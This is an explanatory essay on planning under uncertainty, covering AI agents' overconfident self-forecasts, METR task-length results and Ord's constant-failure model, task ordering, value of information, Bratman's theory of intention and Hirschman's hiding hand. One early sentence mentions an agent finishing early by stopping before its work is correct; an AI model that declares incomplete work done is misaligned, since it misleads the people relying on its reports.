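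Whether a model overestimates or underestimates depends on what it has to predict. *BAGEN* (2026) reports that five frontier models underestimated the number of tokens, or pieces of text, they would use on a task more often than they overestimated it. A forecast that turns out too long is not necessarily cautious, because the agent may have finished early by stopping before its work was correct.

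Models also have trouble predicting which of two tasks will take them longer. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), they did no better than chance on pairs chosen so that the task that looked more complicated wasn't necessarily the slower one. They may do better on ordinary pairs, but the result suggests that they judge how long a task will take by how complicated it looks, much as people are misled by appearances with pronounceable anagrams.

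### Whether failure corrects the forecasts

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract or accept it, gaining $1 if it succeeded and losing $1 if it failed. It could see all its earlier attempts and their results. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could do about half of them, and ran 512 such sequences.

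All the models remained overconfident, despite failing about half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, kept accepting most contracts and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only somewhat less confident, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose.

Sonnet started to benefit from its ability to rank tasks by declining more contracts, though the ability itself did not improve. An agent that accepts every contract breaks even, however well it ranks them. If it accepts only the half that look easiest and succeeds at 70% of those, it makes 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20 per contract offered. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts, so most of the lost profit came from inaccurate forecasts.

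Training can correct a model more thoroughly than a few examples. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model that carried out household chores in a text simulation. At each step, the model stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. It then received a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y was 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

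1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The model does best when its stated confidence c equals its true probability of success p. The average gap between confidence and success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the model still completed as many tasks as before.

The trained model also became better at ranking its chances of success, mainly between tasks. From its first step, it could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to predict which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. It had learned something like a reference class for each task, which is what a difficulty model provides.

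More capable models may be doing the same when they describe themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour and found that frontier models' predictions matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Metcalfe and Wiebe's participants would likewise have predicted their own success on insight problems better by asking how other people had done.

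## The chances of the whole plan, and which part to try first

An agent can judge every part of a plan to be achievable and still be likely to fail, because small risks add up. Suppose a plan has five steps, and each has a 90% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded. The chance that all five succeed is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If 90% is instead each step's chance considered by itself, the plan's chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the steps can only fail together, as when the only risk is a bout of flu that would ruin all five. It is 50% if no two steps can fail together, since the five 10% risks then add up to 50%.

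Having several ways to do a step, by contrast, raises its chance of success. If an agent has three independent ways, each with a 70% chance of working, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or about 3%, so the step succeeds about 97% of the time. But if there is a 10% chance of an obstacle that blocks every way at once, such as a snowstorm, the step can't succeed more than 90% of the time, however many ways there are. With three ways, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.973, or about 88%. The agent also needs time to try another way after one fails.

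Adding alternative ways to do a step helps most at the weakest step. If four steps of a plan each have a 90% chance of success and the fifth has a 70% chance, the plan succeeds 46% of the time. Adding two independent ways of doing the fifth step, each as good as the first, raises this to 64%. Adding two independent ways of doing one of the other steps instead, at 90% each, raises the plan's chance from 46% to only 51%.

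### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying chances can make a likely outcome look unlikely. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him a 50% chance at each. The product is 0.5⁶, or about 2%. Yudkowsky criticised this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, when Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination, which he went on to win.

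Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that people make when they multiply in this way:

1. They don't estimate each stage's chance on the assumption that all the earlier stages went well.
2. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the listed stages may not be necessary.
3. They avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps each have a 99% chance and a cautious forecaster puts each at 90%, the product falls from 90% to 35%.

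He adds that someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

The first mistake can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong and would pass each of six stages 95% of the time, and an 80% chance that he is weak and would pass each 39% of the time. His chance at any one stage, considered by itself, is about 50%. But his chance of passing all six is

0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.39⁶ ≈ 0.15

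This is almost ten times the 2% you get by multiplying six halves together. If he passes the first four stages, he is probably strong, and his chance of passing the last two is about 83%.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's post estimating the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (writing as jefftk, 2016) rejects most of the criticism. He had made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps going well, and he saw only one route with a real chance of working. He agrees that it is hard to imagine having already watched the earlier steps succeed, and that his first version gave too much weight to unspecified "other" failures. But he defends the method because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid the planning fallacy. Businesses also use it to predict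 what share of people will get through every stage of a sale. He says, without giving figures, that these predictions do much better than a single overall guess. However, a business can usually measure each stage on many customers, while someone planning a new project has to guess.

Leaving out a step pushes the estimate the other way, because it treats the step as certain to succeed and so makes the product too high. If a planner lists five steps at 90% and overlooks five more at 95%, the plan's chance of success is 46%, not 59%. Which error is larger probably depends on who makes the list. A sceptic assessing someone else's idea may list too many stages and rate each too low, while the students who predicted when they would finish their theses seem to have made the opposite mistake. A planner can check the product against the success rate of similar plans. If the product is 5% and half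 of similar plans succeed, at least one of the estimates is probably wrong.

### A constant rate of failure

A planner can't multiply the chances of steps that it hasn't identified. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model that requires only the length of the task, measured by how long a person would take to do it. The model assumes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes. If T is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

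S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This happens, for example, when a task consists of many small subtasks of equal length that must all succeed, and each has the same independent chance of failure.

To find the length of task that the agent completes 80% of the time, set S(t) to 0.8 and solve for t:

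t = T × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32T

The length it completes 99% of the time is only about T/70.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes data that can test this. It gives AI agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each agent's results and reads off the task length at which the agent would succeed 50% or 80% of the time. These are the results for three models, the first two on METR's original set of 170 tasks and the third on an enlarged set, as published in February 2026:

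| Model | Completed 50% of the time | Completed 80% of the time, predicted by Ord's model | Completed 80% of the time, METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 63 min |

Ord considered the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough, given the noise in the data. But the prediction for Opus 4.5 is more than three times too high, and the one for Opus 4.6 is more than four times too high. In March 2026, METR reported fixing a mistake that had inflated recent models' 50% lengths. The fix lowered those lengths by up to 20%, but a 20% cut would still leave a prediction of about 3 hours 44 minutes for Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's measure, had already reported that models' 80% lengths were four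 to six times shorter than their 50% lengths, while Ord's model implies only about three times.

### What the mismatch can mean

One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls over time if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong.

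This doesn't fully explain the result for Opus 4.5. On a Weibull curve, the 80% length is 0.32^(1/κ) times the 50% length. A κ of 0.6 gives 44 minutes, which is closer to 27 than 93 is. Getting 27 minutes would require a κ of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other AI agents. Ord writes that he is "pretty puzzled" by this.

A second explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, but T is 1 hour for half the tasks and 16 hours for the other half. Overall, the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of about 3 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 40 minutes. If all tasks had the same constant rate, and the agent still succeeded half the time at 3 hours, it would succeed 80% of the time at 58 minutes. The failure rate seems to fall with length because most of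 the agent's successes on long tasks come from the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can't settle the matter. If the 80% length is less than a quarter of the 50% length, as it is for Opus 4.5, the curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise during each task. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it has a 50% chance on each task in the mixed group. Its overall success rate is then 50%, and the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed is

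1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 ≈ 42%

If every task had been equally hard for it, this would be 25%.

Zhao used such comparisons to estimate how failure rates change within a task, and found no evidence that they fall. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the analysis suggests they rise. But this conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and on METR's newer data the result varies with how METR obtained the human times. Even if the estimates are right, they may only mean that a task's difficulty for an AI agent grows faster than the time a person needs to complete it.

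Which explanation is right matters to a planner that can try again. In the GPT-5 example, if the first attempt at a task fails, the chance that a second succeeds is only 1 in 6, because most failures are on tasks that the agent always fails. If the two attempts were independent, the chance would be 1 in 2. Another attempt by the same agent is therefore a poor substitute for a different way of doing the step.

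The measurements may also be misleading. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original set took between one and four hours. When METR (2026) enlarged the set, its 50% estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes, and the range of uncertainty narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729. If the 50% length were 110 minutes, the low end of the original range, Ord's model would predict an 80% length of 35 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 27. The 80% figure also depends on the shape of the fitted curve, so a few failures on very short tasks can lower it. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, fitted a different model and got 80% lengths about twice as long for recent systems, which would mean nearly an hour for Opus 4.5.

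The newest results extend the range of tasks but give no new support for the constant rate. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers more recent models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. But testing Ord's model requires the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, as well as the length at which they succeed 50% of the time. Performance on METR's tasks also may not carry over to messier work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

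You therefore can't reliably calculate the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time from the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% length one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, though both fit the data about equally well.

### Which part to try first

When one failed part ends a project, the order of work affects how much the agent can expect to spend. Suppose a project has two parts, and the agent finds out whether a part has succeeded only after paying for it. Part A costs 10 and succeeds 90% of the time. Part B costs 20 and succeeds 50% of the time. The project has a 45% chance of success in either order, but the expected costs differ:

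- A first: 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28
- B first: 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 25

In general, let each part have cost c and failure probability q. Starting with A costs c_A + (1 − q_A)c_B on average, and starting with B costs c_B + (1 − q_B)c_A. B should go first if the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

c_B/q_B < c_A/q_A

So the agent should start with the part that has the lowest ratio of cost to failure probability. The ratio is 20/0.5 = 40 for B and 10/0.1 = 100 for A, which puts B first.

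The same rule works for any number of parts. If two neighbouring parts are in the wrong order, swapping them lowers the expected effort for that pair without changing the effort before it or the chance of continuing after it. Repeated swaps put the whole list in order. Ten parts can go in 3,628,800 orders, but the agent only has to calculate ten ratios and sort them.

The estimates can be quite inaccurate without changing the order. In the example, B should go first as long as its chance of failure is above 20%. An agent that estimates this chance at 30% when it is really 50% will still start with B, but it will overestimate the whole project's chance of success.

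Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, similarly advises researchers to start with the part of a project that provides the most information per unit of time. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and a hard one takes 4 hours and has a 40% chance. If the researcher learns the result only at the end of a task, the easy one should go first, because dividing the time by the chance of failure gives 30/0.1 = 300 minutes for the easy task and 240/0.6 = 400 minutes for the hard one.

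Steinhardt also considers a researcher who may notice at any point that a task will fail. If the chance of noticing is the same in every minute, the hard task should go first, by a narrow margin. The ratio rule gives the same answer if it uses the time the researcher expects to spend on each task, including the cases where he stops early. The expected times are about 28 and 157 minutes, so the ratios become about 285 and 262.

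Steinhardt reports that he made little research progress for over a year before he adopted this approach, and then finished a project every four months on average. He had also made other changes, and one person's experience is weak evidence for a general method. The derivation doesn't depend on his experience, but it assumes that the agent can do the parts in any order and that a completed part is worth nothing if another fails.

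### Hardest first

In *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*, Wentworth recommends starting with the hardest part if the planner knows which part that is. When all the parts cost the same, the ratio rule also puts the hardest part first, since the part most likely to fail has the lowest ratio. When costs differ, the rule may put an easier part first. If part B cost 60 instead of 20, its ratio would be 120, and A should go first even though B is five times as likely to fail.

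Wentworth's main argument is about rework, which the rule ignores. In his holiday example, suppose the flights and the hotel each take an hour to plan, and there is an 80% chance of having to redo hotel plans made before the flights. Starting with the hotel then takes 2.8 hours on average, and starting with the flights takes two. The traveller should plan the flights first even if he is certain he can eventually arrange both. Avoiding rework is therefore a reason to settle taut constraints early, separate from the risk that the whole project fails.

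Wentworth allows some exceptions. Doing an easy part first may build confidence or produce something useful for other projects. In an unfamiliar field, it may also show the planner that he was wrong about which parts are hard. Someone who has never built furniture might make a stool before designing a wardrobe. If he finds that he can cut wood accurately but can't get the joints to hold, he knows to work on the wardrobe's joints first.

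### A part nobody knows how to start

People who follow the advice to start with the hardest part can end up working on a problem they have no idea how to approach. One objection to the advice is that a plan containing such a problem gives the planner a reason to question the goal. Before attempting the problem, the planner should ask whether there is any reason to think it can be solved, and whether most of the benefit is available without solving it.

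Suppose a company is building an app for booking childcare and wants every user to see up-to-date bookings at all times, even when their phone has no connection. This is impossible, because a disconnected phone can't receive new bookings. But the company may not need it, since customers can still find childcare if the app shows slightly old data during rare interruptions and resolves any conflicts later. A team that began with the hardest part would have spent its time on an impossible requirement that it could have dropped.

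The objection is weaker when the goal requires every part, because working on the easy parts then achieves nothing unless someone eventually solves the hard one. But the ratio rule only determines the order of the work, not whether to start the project. If part B had a 2% chance of success, it would still go first, and the expected total cost would be 20.2. The whole project would have a 1.8% chance of success, so success would have to be worth more than 20.2/0.018, or about 1,120, to justify starting. With B's original 50% chance, success only had to be worth more than 25/0.45, or about 56.

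### The value of finding out

An agent can often learn something about part of a plan without doing it. Steinhardt gives the example of a researcher who wants to collect a large dataset and train a model on it. Both tasks take a long time, and the data must come first. But the researcher can download a few thousand examples and look through them to see whether the data are suitable.

The *value of finding out* is how much better an agent can expect to do if it learns something before it chooses, compared with choosing now:

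value of finding out = (expected result if it learns first) − (expected result of its best choice now)

Both results leave out the resources that learning uses. A check is worth making if its value, which decision theorists usually call the value of information, is greater than the value of the resources it uses.

Suppose success in the project with parts A and B is worth 60. If the agent starts with B without checking whether it will work, it can expect to gain 0.45 × 60 − 25 = 2. Now suppose a check would reveal for certain whether B will work. Half the time, B won't work, and the agent stops without starting either part, gaining 0. The other half of the time, only A can fail, so the agent does A first and can expect to gain 0.9 × 60 − 28 = 26. The average of 0 and 26 is 13, so the value of the check is 13 − 2 = 11.

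This check is perfect, so no check on B alone can be worth more than 11. The agent can therefore reject any check that requires spending more than 11 without working out how reliable it is. A less reliable check that detects 60% of the cases where B would fail, and never gives a false alarm, is worth 6, because it saves the agent from spending 20 on B in 30% of cases.

If success is worth only 40, the agent shouldn't start the project without checking, because it would expect to lose 7. With the perfect check, it gains 36 − 28 = 8 half the time, so the value of finding out is 4. The check helps here by showing the agent when the project is worth attempting.

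There is some evidence that exploring is worthwhile in practice. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs allocate their resources, estimated through simulation that the labs' output and citations would have fallen substantially if they had not explored. The study did not compare them with real labs that didn't explore.

An answer that wouldn't change what the agent does has no value for the decision. Suppose a 6 a.m. flight costs $100 less than a later one, and the traveller thinks there is a 90% chance that the first train will get him to the airport in time. If it won't, he will take a taxi for $60. Ignoring the train fare, the early flight is cheaper either way, so he can book it without looking at the timetable.

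If the taxi costs $150, the early flight saves him 100 − 0.1 × 150 = $85 on average. If he checks first, he can choose the later flight when the train is too late, which raises the average saving to 0.9 × 100 = $90. The check is worth $5, which is probably enough to justify a minute with the timetable but not an hour on the phone to the railway company.

This also determines when an agent should stop refining a plan and choose. It should keep working on a gap in the plan only while the expected improvement in the choice is worth the time and effort. It may have to consider several checks together, because one can be useless without another. For example, a traveller who needs both a visa and a week off work might not book a trip if he had confirmed only one of them, but would book it if he knew he could get both.

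## When it is rational to commit

Once an agent has stopped checking and made a choice, it still has to decide how firmly to hold to it. It gains little from having decided if it reconsiders whenever something changes, but if it never reconsiders, it will carry on with plans that no longer make sense.

### Settling a question before knowing the means

*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as parts of plans that are usually incomplete. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman, 1992) summarises the theory using one of Bratman's own trips as an example. He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to get from his hotel to the airport. Because he has settled on the flight, he has to find a way to get to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he can dismiss the afternoon limousine without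 considering its price or comfort. That leaves a cab or a bus after the meeting, which he compares on speed, convenience and cost.

Bratman gives two reasons for settling on the flight so early. People have little time to deliberate at the moment of acting, so it helps to do some of the thinking in advance. They also need to coordinate their own activities and to coordinate with other people. His wife can arrange to meet him only if she knows when he will land. He gets both benefits before he has chosen between the cab and the bus.

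An agent who commits to a partial plan must fill in the means by the time he needs them. Bratman requires an agent's plans to be at least as detailed as the agent believes is necessary at that point. Different steps therefore have different deadlines. A traveller can choose a taxi on the morning of his flight, but he may have to apply for a visa two months before. Grosz and Kraus require more at the start, because their agent must already have a full plan for finding the missing steps. But both accounts depend on what the agent believes, so a plan can satisfy either one and still be impossible to carry out.

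### When to reopen a decision

An agent who discovers that a plan is impossible has to rethink it because, according to Bratman, nobody can rationally intend to do something they believe they can't do. Other discoveries only give the agent a reason to consider rethinking the plan. In Bratman's example, someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert arrives to find that the tickets cost more than he expected, though he can still afford them.

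Reconsidering takes time and can upset other plans that depend on the decision. So it may be reasonable for him to go to the play even if he would have switched to the concert after thinking it over, because the improvement would not have been worth the trouble. But he usually has to reconsider to find out whether the improvement would be worth it. Bratman answers that people rely on habits, and that not reconsidering is reasonable if the habit behind it serves the person well enough in the long run.

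Suppose reconsidering a plan takes an agent $10 worth of effort, and one small surprise in twenty would lead it to a change worth $60. Reconsidering after every small surprise then gains $3 on average for $10 of effort. An agent that habitually ignores small surprises will do better, although it will occasionally miss a change worth $60.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected that theories of this kind amount to "rule worship". It seems perverse to follow a useful rule when you can see that breaking it would be better this time. Bratman avoids the objection by applying his account only to cases where the agent doesn't stop to deliberate. He conjectures that designers of planning programs with limited resources may have reason to drop this restriction.

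### What an agent must believe in order to intend

An agent with a gap in its plan may doubt that it will succeed. Philosophers disagree about whether it can still *intend* to succeed, or only hope to. The intention-belief principle, as stated in the lecture notes *Belief, Intention, Intentional Action, and the Simple View*, is that anyone who intends to do something believes they will do it. Marušić and Schwenkler go further in *Intending is Believing* and hold that an intention is itself a belief, based on practical reasoning, about what one will do.

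The best argument for this view is that it explains why a person's intentions have to be consistent. Someone can want to spend Christmas Day both in Boston and in Denver, but it would be irrational to intend both. If intentions are beliefs, this is the ordinary irrationality of believing two things that can't both be true. *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism* (Alonso, 2020) notes that supporters also use the view to explain how people know what they are doing and how intentions help them coordinate.

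Bratman's main counterexample is a man who intends to stop at a bookshop on his way home. He knows he is absent-minded and tends to cycle home on "automatic pilot", so he isn't confident that he will stop, but he still seems to intend to. Bratman therefore proposes the weaker condition that a rational agent doesn't intend to do something it believes it won't do. The cyclist meets this condition because he has no settled belief either way.

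Bratman also requires that an agent be able to carry out all its plans together if its beliefs are true. But suppose a woman has twenty independent plans for the month and a 90% chance of succeeding at each. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so she may reasonably believe that at least one will fail. If that belief is true, she can't carry out all her plans, but she has no reason to give any of them up.

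*Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes a related case. An ambidextrous man plays two difficult video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. The games are linked and shut down if he is about to hit both targets. If he has an independent 30% chance with each hand, he will hit exactly one target 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time, compared with 30% if he plays only one game, so it is sensible to try for both. But he can't rationally intend to hit both, because he knows this is impossible, and he has no more reason to intend one than the other. Bratman concludes that he intends neither, even though he hits a target intentionally if he succeeds.

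The philosopher Richard Holton suggested in 2008 that such a person has *partial intentions*. An agent partially intends to do something when it is one of several alternatives they are pursuing towards the same end. People approach many gaps this way too. If a tree has fallen across a woman's drive, she may plan to try a crowbar, then a chainsaw, then a neighbour with a tractor. She may doubt each method but be confident that one will work. On Holton's account, she can be fully committed to clearing the drive without being fully committed to any one method.

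The main objection is that partial intentions don't serve the purposes of intentions well enough. For example, a traveller's parents can't plan dinner around his partial intention to arrive on the 21st. One can also describe these cases without a new kind of intention. The woman fully intends to try the crowbar and, if that fails, to use the chainsaw. For planning, the important thing is that she keeps the alternatives available and doesn't let anything else depend on the crowbar.

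### Persisting when the evidence says one may fail

Bratman's condition makes it harder to commit rationally to things at which most people fail. A smoker may know that most attempts to quit end in relapse. If this leads her to believe that she will relapse, she can't rationally intend to quit.

Berislav Marušić argued in his 2015 book *Evidence and Agency* that it can be rational for a smoker to resolve to quit and to believe that she will. Whether she smokes is up to her, so she should answer the question "Will I quit?" by deciding whether quitting is worth the difficulty. If she instead predicts her behaviour from statistics, she treats her own choice as something that will happen to her.

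But the people in the statistics could have reasoned the same way, and most of them relapsed. A friend deciding whether to bet on her success would be foolish to ignore this. The argument also covers only what is up to the agent. A traveller may be able to decide that he will get up at three in the morning, but he can't decide that the trains will be running. Nor can someone decide that an unsolved problem will have a solution they can find, so the argument does little to justify confidence that a gap of that kind can be filled.

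In *Grit* (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul defend persistence in long, difficult projects. Such projects often bring setbacks even when they eventually succeed, so someone who reacts to each setback like a detached observer may give up too early. Morton and Paul argue that a person pursuing such a goal can reasonably require more evidence than an observer would before concluding that they will fail.

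One objection is that people can have good reason to persist without judging the evidence differently. Suppose a novelist thinks there is a 50% chance that her book is publishable. Each publisher rejects a publishable book 80% of the time and an unpublishable one every time. After five rejections, the chance that her book is publishable is

0.5 × 0.8⁵ / (0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5) ≈ 25%

Her chance of acceptance from the next five publishers is then 0.25 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 17%. If publication is worth more than six times the effort of five more submissions, she should send them, even though she will probably fail. Morton and Paul's view is stronger when doubt would reduce her effort, because her forecast then affects her chances.

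### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman suggested in 1967 that agents might be better off not knowing how hard their projects will be. He had studied 11 projects financed by the World Bank and concluded that planners underestimate both the difficulties ahead and their own ability to solve them. If they knew about the difficulties, they would turn down projects they could complete. He called the mechanism that conceals the difficulties the *hiding hand*.

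Hirschman's leading example was the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which made its pulp from bamboo. Soon after the mill opened, 85% of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo elsewhere, used timber and looked into faster-growing species. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had known the bamboo would die.

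The argument depends on two errors cancelling out. Suppose a project is worth 100, and a planner expects it to cost 60. Unforeseen difficulties would raise the cost to 120, but the planner's ingenuity, which it also doesn't foresee, would bring it down to 80. A planner that learned only about the difficulties would refuse the project and miss a gain of 20. But if its ingenuity would bring the cost down only to 110, a planner that foresaw neither would take on the project and lose 10. A planner that corrected both errors would make the right decision in both cases.

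Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), tested Hirschman's claim that the hiding hand is typical. He used data on 2,062 infrastructure projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. He compared each project's construction cost, and its use in the first year or so, with the estimates at the time of the decision to build. If Hirschman was right, benefits should usually exceed their estimates by more than costs do. These are the average ratios of actual to estimated figures for some of the eight project types and for all of them together:

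| Project type | Cost | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 |

On average, costs were higher than planned and use was lower. Flyvbjerg reports that about 80% of projects went against Hirschman's pattern and 20% followed it, though he had the cost and benefit figures needed for this comparison for only 327 projects. Denmark's Great Belt bridge followed Hirschman's pattern, costing 45% more than planned but producing benefits 90% higher than planned. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) named the more common pattern in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*. In these cases, planners are too optimistic about both the difficulties and their ability to overcome them, which is the planning fallacy on a large scale.

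*Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (Ika, 2018) replied that Flyvbjerg had tested a straw man by leaving out unintended effects and the costs and benefits over a project's whole life. Ika counted a project as a case of the hiding hand if it was badly managed, for instance by running over budget, but succeeded anyway. In a sample of 161 World Bank projects, such cases were more common than badly managed projects that failed.

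Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, describes how Ika got this result. Project supervisors recalled a project they knew and rated its performance on a seven-point scale. Only 3% of the projects showed the planning fallacy and four times as many, or about 12%, showed the hiding hand, so roughly 85% fitted neither pattern. Flyvbjerg objects that people remember outcomes as better than they were and have an interest in reporting success. He adds that Ika counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so even random answers would produce more successes than failures.

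The uneven scale is a less serious problem than the reliance on memory, and it can't explain much of the result. If supervisors had rated both management and outcome at random on this scale, the hiding hand would have appeared in 3/7 × 4/7 = 24% of projects and the planning fallacy in 3/7 × 3/7 = 18%. The ratio would have been 1.3, but Ika found a ratio of 4.

A third test, *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023), used economic evaluations made before and after the construction of 43 dams completed between 1977 and 2015. About 14 dams (33%) showed the beneficial pattern and about 9 (21%) showed the harmful one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the gains from the beneficial cases came to $11.3 billion, while the losses from the harmful ones came to $2.3 billion.

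The tests disagree partly because they measure different things. Flyvbjerg's comparison can count a worthwhile project as evidence against Hirschman. If planners expected a road to cost 100 and bring benefits of 300, and it cost 140 and brought 270, the comparison would put it in the harmful group despite its net benefit of 130. None of the three studies tests Hirschman's premise that planners would have refused the good projects if they had known the true costs. The paper mill in his own example also lost money throughout the 1970s. Flyvbjerg's data are the best evidence on how estimates usually go wrong, and they give a planner no reason to expect that unforeseen benefits will make up for unforeseen costs.

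### Committing to a Moon landing

In May 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Alan Shepard, the only American who had been to space, had flown for about 15 minutes. No two spacecraft had met in orbit. Nobody knew whether the Moon's surface would support a lander, and NASA had not decided how to get there.

Some evidence supported the commitment. In February 1961, a NASA committee led by George Low had reported that a landing would require no invention or breakthrough. Engineers were already developing large rockets and could calculate how much weight a rocket would have to lift for each approach. These calculations showed that known physics allowed a landing, but not that NASA would solve every engineering problem by 1970.

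According to NASA, managers considered three options:

- Fly a large spacecraft directly from Earth to the Moon's surface and back.
- Assemble the large spacecraft in Earth orbit, then send it to the Moon.
- Leave the main spacecraft in lunar orbit and send down a small lander, which would meet it again afterwards.

*Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the lunar spacecraft, describes how the deadline helped narrow the choice. Direct flight needed a huge new rocket called Nova, which the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun and others thought NASA couldn't develop within the decade. At the start of 1962, the other two options seemed equally feasible within the limits on cost and time. Brainerd Holmes, who ran human spaceflight at NASA, was unsure which to support and asked his deputy, Joseph Shea, to review them.

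The engineer John Houbolt had been promoting the small lander. Alessi's *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?* describes the two-volume report that Houbolt's group issued in October 1961, which argued for this option because it would save weight. The rocket equation shows how large the saving was. To change speed by Δv, a rocket with exhaust velocity v needs a starting mass e^(Δv/v) times its final mass. Going from lunar orbit to the surface and back takes about 3.8 km/s, and the lander's exhaust velocity was about 3.05 km/s. Since e^(3.8/3.05) is about 3.5, each kilogram that makes the round trip needs about 2.5 kilograms of propellant. Leaving a five-tonne capsule in orbit therefore saves about 12 tonnes of propellant, before counting the fuel needed to bring that propellant from Earth.

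The disadvantage was that if the lander failed to meet the main spacecraft, its crew could not get home. Engineers disagreed about how hard the meeting would be. In *Enchanted Rendezvous*, James Hansen's 1995 history of the decision, Clinton Brown of NASA's Langley centre recalled that it would sound to a layman like something "we'll never be able to do" that century. Arthur Vogeley, also at Langley, said his group "didn't think it was very complicated", given the right orbital calculations and controls for the pilot. Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, had opposed the plan because of the risk. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, he accepted it in June 1962, partly because the rest of NASA's leadership agreed. NASA announced its choice on 11 July.

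Before NASA chose a route, it worked on things it would need whichever one it chose. It ordered a guidance system in August 1961 and chose a company to build the crew's capsule that November. In December it approved the Gemini programme, which would let astronauts practise meeting in orbit. Even the July 1962 decision on the route was not quite final. The President's science advisers still had doubts, and *Chariots for Apollo* explains that they had to argue their case before NASA awarded the contract to develop the lander, because changing the plan afterwards would be virtually impossible. In November 1962 NASA chose Grumman to build the lander.

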